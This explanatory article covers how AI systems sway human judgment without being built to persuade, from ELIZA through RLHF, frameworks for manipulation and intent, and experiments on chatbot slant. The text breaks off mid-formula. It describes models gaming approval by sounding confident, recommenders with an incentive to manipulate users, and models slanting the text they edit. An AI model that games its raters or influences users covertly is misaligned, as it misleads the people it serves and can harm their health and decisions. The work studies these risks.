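# Unintended gaming of human judgment by AI systems that were never optimised to persuade

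## What does it mean to game human judgment without trying to persuade?

People often judge a machine by how well its text reads, how sure it sounds, or how high on the page a result appears, all of which are easier to see than whether it is right. An AI system can benefit from these habits even if nobody gave it the aim of changing anyone's mind. Unintended gaming of human judgment happens when people rate such a system more highly than it deserves because of how its makers built or trained it. The effect is older than machine learning, and the best-known early case is a 1960s program that did not learn.

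*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote to hold typed conversations in English. The program scanned the user's sentence from left to right for keywords, each of which could have a rank, and built its reply around the highest-ranking one. In "I know everybody laughed at me", the word "everybody" could outrank "I", because people who use words like "everybody" often have one person in mind. The reply would then be "Who in particular are you thinking of".

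Each keyword came with templates for taking a sentence apart and stock phrases for building a reply. One template matched any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". "It seems that you hate me" fits it, so the program took the word "hate" and inserted it into a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you". It would have handled any other word, or a nonsense syllable, the same way. When the program found no keyword, it printed a filler such as "Please go on" or a rearranged copy of something the user had typed earlier containing "my". This last method produced the most impressive line in the published conversation. The user types the single word "Bullies", and the program prints a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend having made her come there. The question reads like insight, but it appeared because the program had found no keyword in what she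 typed. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried held about 50 keywords.

The therapist's manner came from a script called DOCTOR, a separate file of rules that Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) carefully distinguish from ELIZA itself. Weizenbaum chose the role because a psychiatrist may pretend to know almost nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose. The patient also credits the listener with knowledge and insight. Weizenbaum wrote that these assumptions are "the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

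Some users contributed a good deal to the illusion that ELIZA understood them. Weizenbaum found a few of them very hard to convince that no human was typing. His own secretary had watched him work on the program and knew what it was, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" This anecdote comes from Weizenbaum's later writings, which the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) collects. The project also found several versions of the famous ELIZA conversation in the archives, with signs that someone had tidied the text by hand before publication. The evidence for the program's side of the conversation is stronger. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) reports that the recovered original code, running the 1966 script, matched the published dialogue in all but two places.

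ELIZA's program was not optimised to make users believe anything. It had no model of the user, no record of whom it had fooled, and no way to change its rules in response to results. But Weizenbaum, who wrote it, stated openly that one of its principal objectives so far had been "the concealment of its lack of understanding", and he chose a role for it in which ignorance would not show. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, makes a good case that he wanted a platform for studying how people interpret machines, which required an illusion to study. He had not designed ELIZA to make people grow attached to it, and he was startled by how quickly they did. Shrager adds that the illusion does not depend on users making an abnormal error, because people routinely assign meaning to what they hear and did the same with ELIZA.

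### Why shortcuts usually work

A heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge something by an easy cue instead of checking it. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman compared heuristics to the way people judge distance by eye. The sharper an object looks, the closer it seems. This rule has some validity because distant objects usually look blurrier, but it makes people overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them on clear days.

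Several cues of this kind matter for judging machines:

- Fluency: a statement that reads easily seems true.
- Confidence: a speaker who shows no doubt seems to know.
- Social proof: what many others believe or choose seems right.
- Rank: the result at the top of a list seems the best one.
- Lifelike movement: a thing that moves as if towards a goal seems to have one, and to be competent at reaching it.

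The clearest demonstration involves fluency. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment in which Reber and Schwarz showed people true and false statements in black or yellow letters on a white background. After a single reading, people judged the yellow statements true at about the rate of chance. They judged the black ones true more often than that, regardless of whether they were true.

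People have sensible reasons to rely on fluency when they judge claims. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing* points out that nobody has time to verify every claim in a day, and according to *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, people have learned from experience that what is easy to process tends to be true. Something similar probably holds for polish and confidence among human speakers, since a person who can talk smoothly about kidney disease has usually studied it. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* describes how researchers who see the mind as a toolbox of simple rules, such as "imitate the majority", call a rule rational when it fits the environment in which people use it. A machine that writes smoothly about everything changes that environment, so the rule of trusting fluency fits it less well.

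Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments shows how badly a cue without content can mislead. Subjects heard that a group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, or the reverse, and estimated the chance that one member was an engineer. Without further information, they answered correctly, 0.7 or 0.3. Then they read a sketch of a man called Dick, who was 30, married, able and popular with colleagues, none of which bears on the question. Now they answered 0.5 in both conditions, ignoring the group's proportions, which were the only relevant evidence they had.

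### Optimising for a stand-in

ELIZA's rules stayed as Weizenbaum wrote them, but most current systems get their behaviour from optimisation, which means repeatedly adjusting a system to raise a number. A computer must be able to record that number, and it usually can't record what designers want, such as sound advice or a good film for the evening. So they pick a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as a rating or a click. The makers of Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that began at Microsoft in Asia, optimised its architecture for the number of conversational turns per session. According to *Artificial Influence* (2023), it reached 23, compared with an average of nine in text conversations between people. A long conversation may be a sign of good company or of a lonely person who cannot put the phone down, and the number of turns doesn't distinguish between them.

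For chatbots the central method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers begin with a language model, a system that has learned to continue text by predicting the next word across an enormous body of writing. They show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. Training needs far more verdicts than people could supply, so the developers fit a second system, the reward model, to predict the choices. It assigns each answer a score *r*, and in the standard version the scores relate to the choices like this:

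P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the scores are equal, either answer is equally likely to be chosen, and if A scores one point higher, it is chosen about 73 per cent of the time. In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the score for drifting too far from the starting model, in part because a model optimised too strongly for the score produces bad answers that score well.

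In that procedure, only the raters can check whether an answer is true. Suppose a rater can verify six questions in ten and picks whichever answer sounds surer on the other four. Two equally accurate and equally confident models would split the ten comparisons five to five. If one of them then became surer in tone but no more accurate, it would still win three of the six verifiable questions, but it would also win all four of the others, for a total of seven. A reward model that could not distinguish the two kinds of question would score the surer tone about 0.85 points higher. Training would then push the model towards that tone on every question, including those where the model's answer is a guess.

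This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once it is used as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point about British monetary policy in 1975. Before training, confidence and knowledge went together well enough for a rater to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. Optimisation does nothing to preserve that connection. It favours whatever raises the score most easily, and a model can learn to sound sure more easily than it can learn to be right.

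Approval still has some value as a guide despite the law. *Artificial Influence* cites results for GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, whose score on a test of truthful answering rose from roughly 29 to 59 per cent after RLHF. Raters often prefer the true answer, but problems arise when they can't tell which answer is true.

### One wrong answer, three histories

Suppose a man who takes lisinopril for his blood pressure asks a chatbot whether he can also take ibuprofen every day for a bad back. The chatbot replies, "Yes, the two are safe together," and the man believes it. The answer is wrong, because ibuprofen can make lisinopril less effective and the combination can harm the kidneys. The chatbot could have arrived at this answer in quite different ways.

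A *design effect* comes from how people built, worded or laid out the system, and no feedback loop rewarded it. Suppose the model was trained only to predict text, and much of its training text about medicines came from leaflets written in flat, certain sentences. It writes in that style whether it is right or wrong. The clinic that runs it prints every answer in the typeface it uses for official advice. The man trusts the answer because of its wording and its official appearance. ELIZA is another example, though a less innocent one, because Weizenbaum wanted to hide the program's lack of knowledge.

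In *approval-driven gaming*, training or selection rewards human approval, clicks or watch time, and the system learns what earns them. Here the developers used RLHF with raters who knew little about drug interactions and preferred a plain yes to "that depends on your kidneys, ask your pharmacist". Training made the plain yes more common, though nobody wanted patients to believe false things about ibuprofen.

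In *optimised persuasion*, someone trained, prompted or selected the system to change what people believe or do. For example, a pharmacy chain might instruct its chatbot to get customers to buy ibuprofen, and the chatbot's "yes" to a customer's question then removes an obstacle to the sale.

Few people would dispute how to classify the clinic or the pharmacy chain, but the rated model is harder to classify. A rating expresses a rater's belief about an answer as a number, so training for ratings can fairly be described as training to produce a belief. The argument is stronger for watch time, because watching is a behaviour, and developers who select a recommender for watch time are selecting it for its effect on behaviour. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists approval, clicks and watch time among the signals that a system might learn to game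 by manipulation even when its designers don't intend it to. It gives the example of a recommender that nudges people into a long video series, which they keep watching after they lose interest because of the time they have already spent on it.

Developers who train a model on human approval want good answers, and the model can earn a high rating by giving one. The pharmacy's chatbot, by contrast, meets its aim only when the customer buys. That difference seems enough to distinguish the two cases, at least in what the people behind them want. Whether the trained systems differ much internally depends on what intent could mean for a machine, a question *Artificial Influence* leaves open. Some models trained on approval may turn out to work very much like persuaders.

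The boundary matters in practice, most obviously for assigning blame. The pharmacy chain set out to influence the customer, whereas the developers took a risk with a proxy they could have examined more closely, which looks more like negligence than deceit. They are still at fault, and Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems even when those systems behave in ways the designers did not foresee.

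Each case also needs a different fix. The clinic can change its typeface and add a warning, and the change should last because no training pushes against it. If the developers only forbid the plain yes and keep collecting the same ratings, the model may well learn another way to sound sure, so they need raters who can check drug interactions, or a different reward. The pharmacy has to withdraw its instruction.

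An evaluator who has only the six words cannot tell which of these repairs is needed. The evaluator can learn more from the training records, or by changing the situation and asking again. If the evaluator tells the pharmacy's chatbot that the man has already bought his ibuprofen, a yes can no longer help make the sale. The same news should make little difference to the answer from the clinic's model, which never had a sale to make.

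## When does influence count as unintended?

Once the man has bought his ibuprofen, the pharmacy's chatbot has nothing more to gain from saying yes. Several researchers define intent in machines by this kind of dependence: a system intends an effect if it would have no reason to act as it does were the effect already certain. But intent is only part of what people mean when they call an influence manipulative. Carroll and colleagues distinguish four ingredients, which they call axes:

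- Incentive: changing people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences raises the reward a system receives in training.
- Intent: it makes sense to describe the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective.
- Covertness: people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: people end up worse off.

Covertness separates manipulation from persuasion, which people know about and agree to, and from coercion, which they know about but don't agree to. It is harder to say what people must be unaware of for an influence to count as covert. Hardly anyone knows how a recommender picks its items, so a loose definition would make all recommenders covert. Harm has to be judged against what would otherwise have happened, and people with different values will choose different comparisons. Not every change in a person can count as harm, since a program that orders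 maths exercises to help pupils learn is meant to change what they believe.

Hidden and harmful effects can also happen by accident, so we have to judge whether an influence was intended mostly by looking at incentive and intent.

### How a diagram reveals an incentive

A causal influence diagram shows the situation in which a system learns. Its nodes represent the system's decisions, relevant features of the world (such as the user's mood), and the reward the system is trained to increase. Arrows run from causes to effects. The system has an incentive to influence something if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that thing, to its reward.

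Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender that chooses a post to suit the user's current state. The post earns a reward now, and it also affects the state the user will be in next time. If the developers train the recommender to maximise its total reward over many rounds, the diagram contains this path:

post now → user's state later → reward later

A recommender trained on engagement over a long period can gain by making the user easier to keep engaged. If the developers train it only on the immediate click, it no longer gains from changing the user in this way, though it might still gain from a misleading headline. A longer period allows more influence, since no recommender can get a person addicted in a single step.

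An incentive to manipulate is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulative behaviour. A system with such an incentive may have too little data or capacity to discover that manipulation is rewarded, or training may settle on some other behaviour that works well enough. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system whose internal settings are still random could, by a very unlikely chance, behave as manipulatively as possible. A more likely case is a language model that learns manipulation from novels and web pages full of flattery and guilt trips, because training rewards it for predicting those passages correctly whether or not they would move a reader. Even so, Carroll and colleagues expect much of the manipulation that systems learn in practice to come from incentives, so the diagram is worth drawing. Drawing it can be difficult because it requires deciding, for instance, how to separate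 a user's beliefs from their preferences.

### Intent as the reason for an action

Alice waters her plants, but she would no longer want to if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends their growth. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to introduce its definition of intention, which builds on earlier work. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) had proposed that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had the action made no difference to that outcome. The definitions need only a set of options, a measure of reward and a causal model, so they can apply to software without any claim about consciousness.

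Leaving out some refinements, an agent that chooses *a* when it could have chosen *b* does so in order to affect an outcome *O* if

E[U(*a*)] ≤ E[U(*b*), with *O* held as *a* would have left it]

The left side of the inequality is the average reward from *a*, and the right side is the average reward from *b* if *O* were guaranteed to turn out as it does under *a*. *O* may be a set of several outcomes, but no smaller part of the set may satisfy the inequality. This condition excludes by-products.

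Suppose the pharmacy chain gives its chatbot one point per sale. Of every hundred customers who ask about ibuprofen, 60 buy it if the chatbot simply says yes, and 20 buy it if the chatbot says "ask your pharmacist". Saying yes earns 0.6 points on average and the cautious answer earns 0.2. If the sales from saying yes were guaranteed whichever answer the chatbot gave, the cautious answer would also earn 0.6. The chatbot would then have no reason to prefer saying yes, so it intends the sales. Some customers will also damage their kidneys. If that damage were guaranteed but the sales were not, saying yes would still earn more, so the chatbot does not intend the damage. Ward and colleagues conclude the same about a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy his neighbour's car. He does not intend to destroy the car, because its destruction is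 not part of his reason for setting the fire.

The two definitions differ over what the agent intends. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient acts to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, nobody would say the surgeon intended the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore say that the agent intends the best of the outcomes it considers possible. Ward and colleagues found a fault in that rule. If a recommender earns most when a user falls asleep with the app running, the rule implies that it intends people to watch only when they are asleep, even though it cannot make them fall asleep. Ward and colleagues instead tie intent to the circumstances in which the system's choice makes a difference.

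Their main example also shows that a finding of intent may settle little. Half of a recommender's users want comedy and half want drama. They watch anything that matches their taste, and they also watch addictive content whatever their taste. The recommender gets a reward of 1 when a user watches and 0 otherwise, so showing everyone addictive content earns 1 on average and showing everyone comedy earns 0.5. If users were guaranteed to watch, comedy would earn 1 as well, so the addictive recommender intends people to watch. But a helpful recommender that matches each user's taste also earns 1 and passes the same test for the same reason. The two recommenders differ in how they get people to watch, so showing that a system intends to influence people does not yet show that it intends to manipulate them.

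The verdict also depends on how someone models the situation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless it is diverted onto a side track, where hitting a man would stop it. Someone who diverts the trolley intends only the collision if the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, but intends the death too if a single variable covers both. A chatbot trained by RLHF poses a similar problem. If a confident answer earns a high rating by making the rater believe it, the belief is a means to the rating, and a system that pursues ratings intends it. If raters reward a crisp style even when they doubt the content, belief is a by-product.

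Ward and colleagues proved that intent, like an incentive, requires a path from the decision through the outcome to the reward. If a diagram has no such path, intent is ruled out, but finding one shows only that intent is possible. To go further, an evaluator can guarantee the outcome and see whether the system's behaviour changes. But this version of the definition assumes that the system adapts well to any change in its situation, and Ward and colleagues concede that it is unclear how far language models do. A chatbot that agrees with users out of something like habit, for example, might keep agreeing even when the outcome is guaranteed.

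### Whose intent?

The system, its designer and the company that deploys it can have different intentions. Weizenbaum wanted to hide ELIZA's lack of understanding, but ELIZA had no reward to pursue. A developer may train a general chatbot to give good answers and then sell access to a pharmacy chain, which instructs it to sell ibuprofen. The chain then intends to influence customers even though the developer does not.

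An AI system can also fail to learn the aim its designers intended. In the video game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the far end of the level. The agent learned to run to the far end, and it ignored the coin when the researchers moved it. Similarly, a firm could train a chatbot to persuade and end up with one that has only learned to write long messages.

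A model might learn to say whatever makes people believe it because being believed led to good ratings, even though neither its developer nor the company using it wanted that. This would still be unintended gaming, since nobody gave the model the aim of changing minds, but the model would have functional intent, meaning that it would say things because of their effect on people. "Unintended" describes what the people who built and deployed the model wanted, so the model could still cause harm when someone blocks its usual way of earning approval.

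### Does manipulation require intent?

Many philosophers think that manipulation requires intent. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define it as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. On their account, people who are persuaded or coerced can explain afterwards why they acted, whereas a manipulated person acts for reasons that somebody else has arranged and hidden. The attempt to hide the influence is central to this definition, and it is hard to see how there could be an attempt without someone, or something, making it.

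*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) gives a good counterexample to the view that manipulation requires an intention to trick, and it applies here as well. A website owner uses software that shows visitors different designs and automatically keeps whichever sells more. The winning design contains a well-known trick. The owner wanted sales and never meant to deceive anyone, but visitors face the same trick as if the owner had designed it deliberately.

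Susser and colleagues require the covert exploitation itself to be intentional. A defender of the intent requirement would therefore stretch their definition by replying that the owner intended to influence visitors and merely left the method to the software. It seems better to blame the owner for carelessness, not manipulation. The philosopher Marcia Baron, whom Carroll and colleagues cite, takes a position in between. She holds that a manipulator must have an aim and be reckless about how to achieve it, but need not be aware of intending to manipulate.

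Dropping intent altogether also has a drawback. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system that is still trying out actions more or less at random and happens to do something covert, harmful and well rewarded. "Manipulation" seems the wrong word for this single accident, since the system does not act this way consistently.

Klenk's own proposal replaces intent with indifference. On this account, an influence is manipulative if it aims at some effect and its method was not chosen in order to reveal reasons to the person. A fraudster who poses as a child in distress, for example, would use any other story that worked. The account doesn't require mental states, because a method can have a function without anyone having an intention. A "watch next" button is manipulative if it is there to keep people watching and showing them reasons to watch is no part of its function. Klenk links this to the philosopher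 Harry Frankfurt's idea of the bullshitter, who doesn't care whether what he says is true.

Klenk himself raises the most serious difficulty, which is that all generative AI might turn out to be manipulative, making the label useless. One answer is that he excludes accidental influence, and a system that only predicts text isn't aiming to affect its readers. But he also counts it as an advantage of his view that it covers language models that string words together without regard for truth, and these positions are in tension. He suggests comparing a system's output with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons, and treating a gap as a sign of indifference. This test works only if the comparison holds the system's knowledge fixed. A chatbot that had never learned about the link between lisinopril and kidneys would leave it out even if its aim were to explain, and an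 evaluator who compared its answer with a pharmacist's would mistake ignorance for indifference.

Outcome-based views classify an output by its likely effect on people, regardless of what produced it. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, call an output manipulative if it is likely to change people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour, does so by exploiting biases and heuristics or by misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade their decision-making. They introduce manipulation by quoting Susser and colleagues, who include the word "intentionally", but their own working definition leaves intent out. This is useful in practice because an evaluator can apply the definition without settling what a model wants, or whether it wants anything.

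A pharmacist who misreads a label and assures a customer that two drugs are safe together has made an honest error. The assurance is convincing and leaves the customer less able to make a good decision, but few people would call it manipulation. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that philosophers usually don't count causing a false belief by accident as deception either. They also discuss a weaker notion, under which a model deceives if it persistently misleads users who predictably misread it, regardless of its motives. Requiring persistence excludes the pharmacist, who erred once, but could include a chatbot that repeats its error to thousands of people. An evaluator would then have to judge a pattern of answers over time rather than a single output. Williams and colleagues add that under this weaker notion a model's internal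 states no longer bear on whether it deceives, although much research on detecting deception aims to examine those states.

The condition about decision-making also needs its own evidence. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that people can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, and that anyone who claims a loss of autonomy must therefore show it empirically.

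### The ibuprofen answer under each definition

Take the chatbot's answer again, "Yes, the two are safe together", and suppose that three differently trained models give it in identical words.

The clinic's model was rewarded only for predicting the next word in its training data, and the diagram contains no reader. Copying the confident tone of medical leaflets could increase its reward, but whether anyone believed its text had no effect. It therefore had no incentive to influence anyone and, by Ward and colleagues' result, no functional intent to do so.

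An RLHF model's answer affects what the rater believes, which affects the rating. The model was never rewarded for what the man with the bad back believed, so whether it intends him to believe the answer depends on what it learned from the raters. It may have picked up a habit of sounding sure, or it may have learned to make whoever is reading believe it. The case is clearer on Klenk's account. He wrote in 2024 that systems like ChatGPT could not yet tune their output to goals other than predicting text, but RLHF had already tuned ChatGPT to win approval. If a sure tone survived training because it pleased raters who couldn't check the facts, then revealing reasons does not explain the tone.

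The third model also belongs to the pharmacy chain, but this time the chain trained it for sales instead of just instructing it. The model's answer affects what the customer believes, that belief affects whether the customer buys, and a purchase earns the model a reward, so the training is now about the customer.

| Definition | Trained only to predict text | Trained by RLHF | Trained to persuade |
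|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive to influence people | No | Yes, towards raters | Yes, towards customers |
| Functional intent that the man believe the answer | No | Possible | Yes, if the training worked |
| Covertness | No attempt to hide | He is unlikely to know what raters rewarded | Yes, unless the chain discloses its aim |
| Harm | Risk to his kidneys | The same risk | The same risk |
| Intentional, hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No | No, if the developers wanted only good answers | Yes, if the chain hides its aim |
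| Indifference to revealing reasons (Klenk) | Probably not, since it aims at no effect | Yes, where raters could not check | Yes |
| Likely effect of the output (El-Sayed and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The outcome-based definition is the easiest to apply, but it classifies all three models the same way, so it is enough to warn the man but not to identify which model to retrain. The other definitions disagree most about the RLHF model, because its developers rewarded convincing answers when they wanted good ones.

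## How do chatbots sway people when nobody asked them to?

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from one another, which they call epistemic vigilance. They see other people's ignorance as a fairly small danger, since others are wrong about as often as we are and know things we don't. The bigger danger is that speakers have their own interests, which a false statement may serve better than a true one. If listeners had no defence against this, listening would no longer be worthwhile.

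A listener can be vigilant and still trusting. Sperber and colleagues give the example of a crowded street, where people stroll without worrying about collisions because, mostly without noticing, they keep track of where everyone is going and pay closer attention when somebody looks distracted or aggressive.

Some psychologists think that people believe a statement first and check it later. In an experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, people read supposed translations of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then saw a signal that the sentence was true or false. If the experimenters distracted them during a "false" signal, they tended to remember the sentence as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna is. When other researchers used statements whose falsity would matter to a reader, such as "Patrick is a good father",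 the automatic belief disappeared. The man who asks about ibuprofen cares about the answer, so we would expect him to be on his guard.

### Traits that give no reason to doubt

Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, suggests why the man might believe the chatbot anyway. A vigilant listener looks for reasons to doubt a statement, such as hesitation, a hidden motive or a history of mistakes, and accepts it by default if he finds none. A chatbot gives him few such reasons, because it writes smoothly, seems kind and has nothing obvious to gain. Maynard calls these traits "honest non-signals" because they are real but don't carry the information they would in a person. A doctor's kindness takes attention that she could give to another patient, so the patient can learn something about her from it, whereas a chatbot gives up nothing by being kind for as long as the conversation lasts.

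People already know how to discount claims that anyone can make easily, such as a seller calling a product the best. Maynard argues that a chatbot's answer is harder to discount because readers can't see how little effort it took, and a person would have needed expertise to write the same text. Advertisements also have a visible seller and address everybody at once, while a chatbot responds to the particular question, which would take a person effort.

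Some evidence suggests that apparent disinterest matters. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes work by Tormala and Lu, who found that people are more receptive to messages against their own views when they hear that an AI wrote them. People consider an AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading than a person. This fits Maynard's prediction but is harder to reconcile with his explanation that such traits trigger reactions suited to human speakers, because Tormala and Lu's participants knew the source was a machine and trusted it more for that reason.

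Maynard distinguishes his hypothesis from automation bias, the well-documented tendency of pilots, doctors and others to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. People with automation bias know they are using a decision aid, but in Maynard's account the mistake comes earlier, when conversation leads people to trust the machine as they would a person. It is hard to tell the two apart by watching someone accept a wrong answer, since the man with the bad back fails to check in either case. An experiment could separate them by giving people the same wrong advice in a bare table and in a friendly reply. Automation bias alone would predict similar trust in both, while Maynard's hypothesis predicts more trust in the reply.

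He expects the effect to weaken when users are more careful, either because someone has warned them that the system may mislead them or because they know that a decision is important and think it through. Knowing the subject and comparing the answer with other sources should also help. So should repeated experience of the system's errors, provided that users notice them, which can be hard. For example, a man whose kidneys slowly get worse may never connect this with a chatbot's advice.

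Warnings lower people's reported trust. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), 384 people who saw structured information about the risks of using language models for health questions rated their trust at 2.73 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.13 among 116 who saw none. But lower general trust does not necessarily protect people from a particular answer. In an experiment on writing assistants, described below, warnings made no difference to how far opinions moved.

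The hypothesis remains largely untested. Maynard writes that direct tests "remain to be conducted" and presents the work as a source of hypotheses. He also speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable because they use chatbots more and are better at finding reasons for what they already believe, but he grants that the same experience could make them better judges. The problem also might not last, since people learned to distrust advertising over the twentieth century and may become similarly wary of a chatbot's fluency.

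### Longer answers and surer wording

Experiments have tested two of the cues more directly. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, so when it answers a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter it chooses can be used to measure its confidence. This probability often tracks reasonably well how likely the answer is to be right, but users normally see only the wording of the answer.

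*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the accuracy of language models with people's estimates of it. In the study, 301 people in the United States read a series of questions, each with a model's explanation of its answer, and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct. The questions were either trivia or exam questions that most people without training could only guess at, so participants had little to go on but the explanations. In one experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations and tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. The other 179 read explanations that the researchers had varied, with three lengths and three degrees of certainty in the wording. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

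Matching the wording of answers to the model's own probability, so that uncertain answers came with uncertain phrasing, moved people's estimates closer to the models' real accuracy and helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

The wording of the default explanations may only partly explain why people overestimated the models. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, and the models got only 50 to 63 per cent of them right. People who had seen chatbots do well on easier questions may have expected the same in the experiment. The effect of length is less open to this doubt because it comes from comparing longer explanations with shorter ones.

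Length doesn't always matter, however. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), fitting a chatbot's answers to the user's context made them 21 words longer, but neither length nor readability predicted how far people's confidence moved. Both changed along with the tailoring and warmth being tested, so the analysis could not isolate their effects. Twenty-one extra words may also be too few to make a difference. The difference between the two studies suggests that length sways people mainly when they have little else to judge by, as with an exam question in a subject they never studied.

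Chatbots seem to word their answers confidently by default. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports that a model's default responses lacked words like "might" and "possibly", so the experimenters used them unchanged as the neutral condition and added phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "Undoubtedly" to make the others. Wrong answers also look similar to right ones. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people rated whether chatbot answers about gardening, maths and medicine contained enough information to judge their accuracy. Correct answers averaged 3.45 and incorrect ones 3.38, a tiny gap given that individual ratings typically varied by more than a point.

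Steyvers and colleagues' measurements show that a model often has a confidence score that falls when it is likely to be wrong, but its default wording doesn't convey that score. Maynard's claim that models have nothing like the doubt that makes a person hesitate therefore seems too strong. The fault lies partly in how developers train and present the model, and they can change both.

### Slant without instructions

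A chatbot can also change opinions without saying anything false. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work, and the 1968 student protests that led to university departments of Ethnic Studies. One group read summaries from Wikipedia. Another read factually accurate summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had told only to act as a historian and teacher. Two more groups read GPT-4o summaries with a deliberately liberal or conservative framing. Everyone then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

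Readers of the Wikipedia summaries averaged 3.47 and readers of the default GPT-4o summaries 3.57, as if one reader in ten had moved a single step towards the liberal end of the scale. This is a small effect (0.14 standard deviations), and the deliberately liberal summaries moved opinion about twice as far. Shu and colleagues also found that GPT-4o tended to frame a wide range of similar events in a liberal way, even when it wasn't told to act as a historian.

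The evidence for the default effect is fragile. When Shu and colleagues analysed liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately, the default summaries had no significant effect in any group. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a Bayesian analysis moderately favoured no effect in each of them, which is hard to reconcile with a real average effect. A difference between GPT-4o and Wikipedia also doesn't show which text was slanted. If the effect is real, the slant could come from GPT-4o's training text, which would make it a design effect, or from the preferences of the people who rated its answers. The experiment can't distinguish between these origins.

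Models also slant people's writing when they edit it. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine models human-written posts and arguments on 13 contested topics and told them to preserve the original voice and meaning. The researchers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after the edit. On a set of Twitter posts, edits by Gemma 3, an open model from Google, moved the text towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where they moved it towards "against". Most of the other models behaved similarly. Yet the models expressed a favourable opinion of atheism when asked about it directly, so a model's stated opinion is a poor guide to how it will edit.

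Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes two experiments on whether a slanted writing assistant changes the writer's own mind. Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues ran them with 2,582 participants. In the larger one, people wrote a short essay on standardised testing. Some had an autocomplete tool whose suggestions favoured the tests, and they could accept a phrase of about 24 words by pressing a key. Their opinions ended up nearly half a point more favourable to the tests, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted no suggestions, and it was larger than the shift among people who read the same arguments in a list beforehand.

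In the other experiment, the researchers had recorded people's opinions weeks before the writing task. They warned some participants about the bias before the task and told others afterwards, but neither reduced the shift in opinions. Most people who saw the suggestions thought the tool was reasonable and balanced.

The researchers deliberately programmed the suggestions to favour one side, which makes the tool a case of optimised persuasion. The size of the shift shows how far people move when suggestions lean strongly, but it doesn't show that ordinary autocomplete leans that far. Tsirtsis and colleagues provide part of that evidence. The models they tested added slant despite instructions to preserve meaning, but the study measured the text and not its effect on the writer. The autocomplete experiments also don't identify the mental process involved. People may infer their opinions from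 what they have just written, or the suggested arguments may simply come to mind more easily afterwards. Neither explanation has much to do with trusting fluent or confident text.

### How a small slant could spread

Tsirtsis and colleagues also calculated what edits like these could do to a whole social network. In their model, everyone starts with an opinion between 0 and 1. At each step, a person's new opinion is a weighted average of that starting opinion, with weight λ, and the opinions that other people in the network appear to hold, with weight 1 − λ. A high λ means a stubborn person. An AI edits every post, so someone whose opinion is *x* appears to hold the opinion

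f(*x*) = *mx* + (1 − *m*)ν

Here ν is the opinion towards which the AI pulls, and *m*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that the original opinion keeps. The one-off bias is the average distance by which a single round of editing would move the starting opinions. If everyone is equally stubborn and friends influence each other equally, the average opinion eventually shifts by

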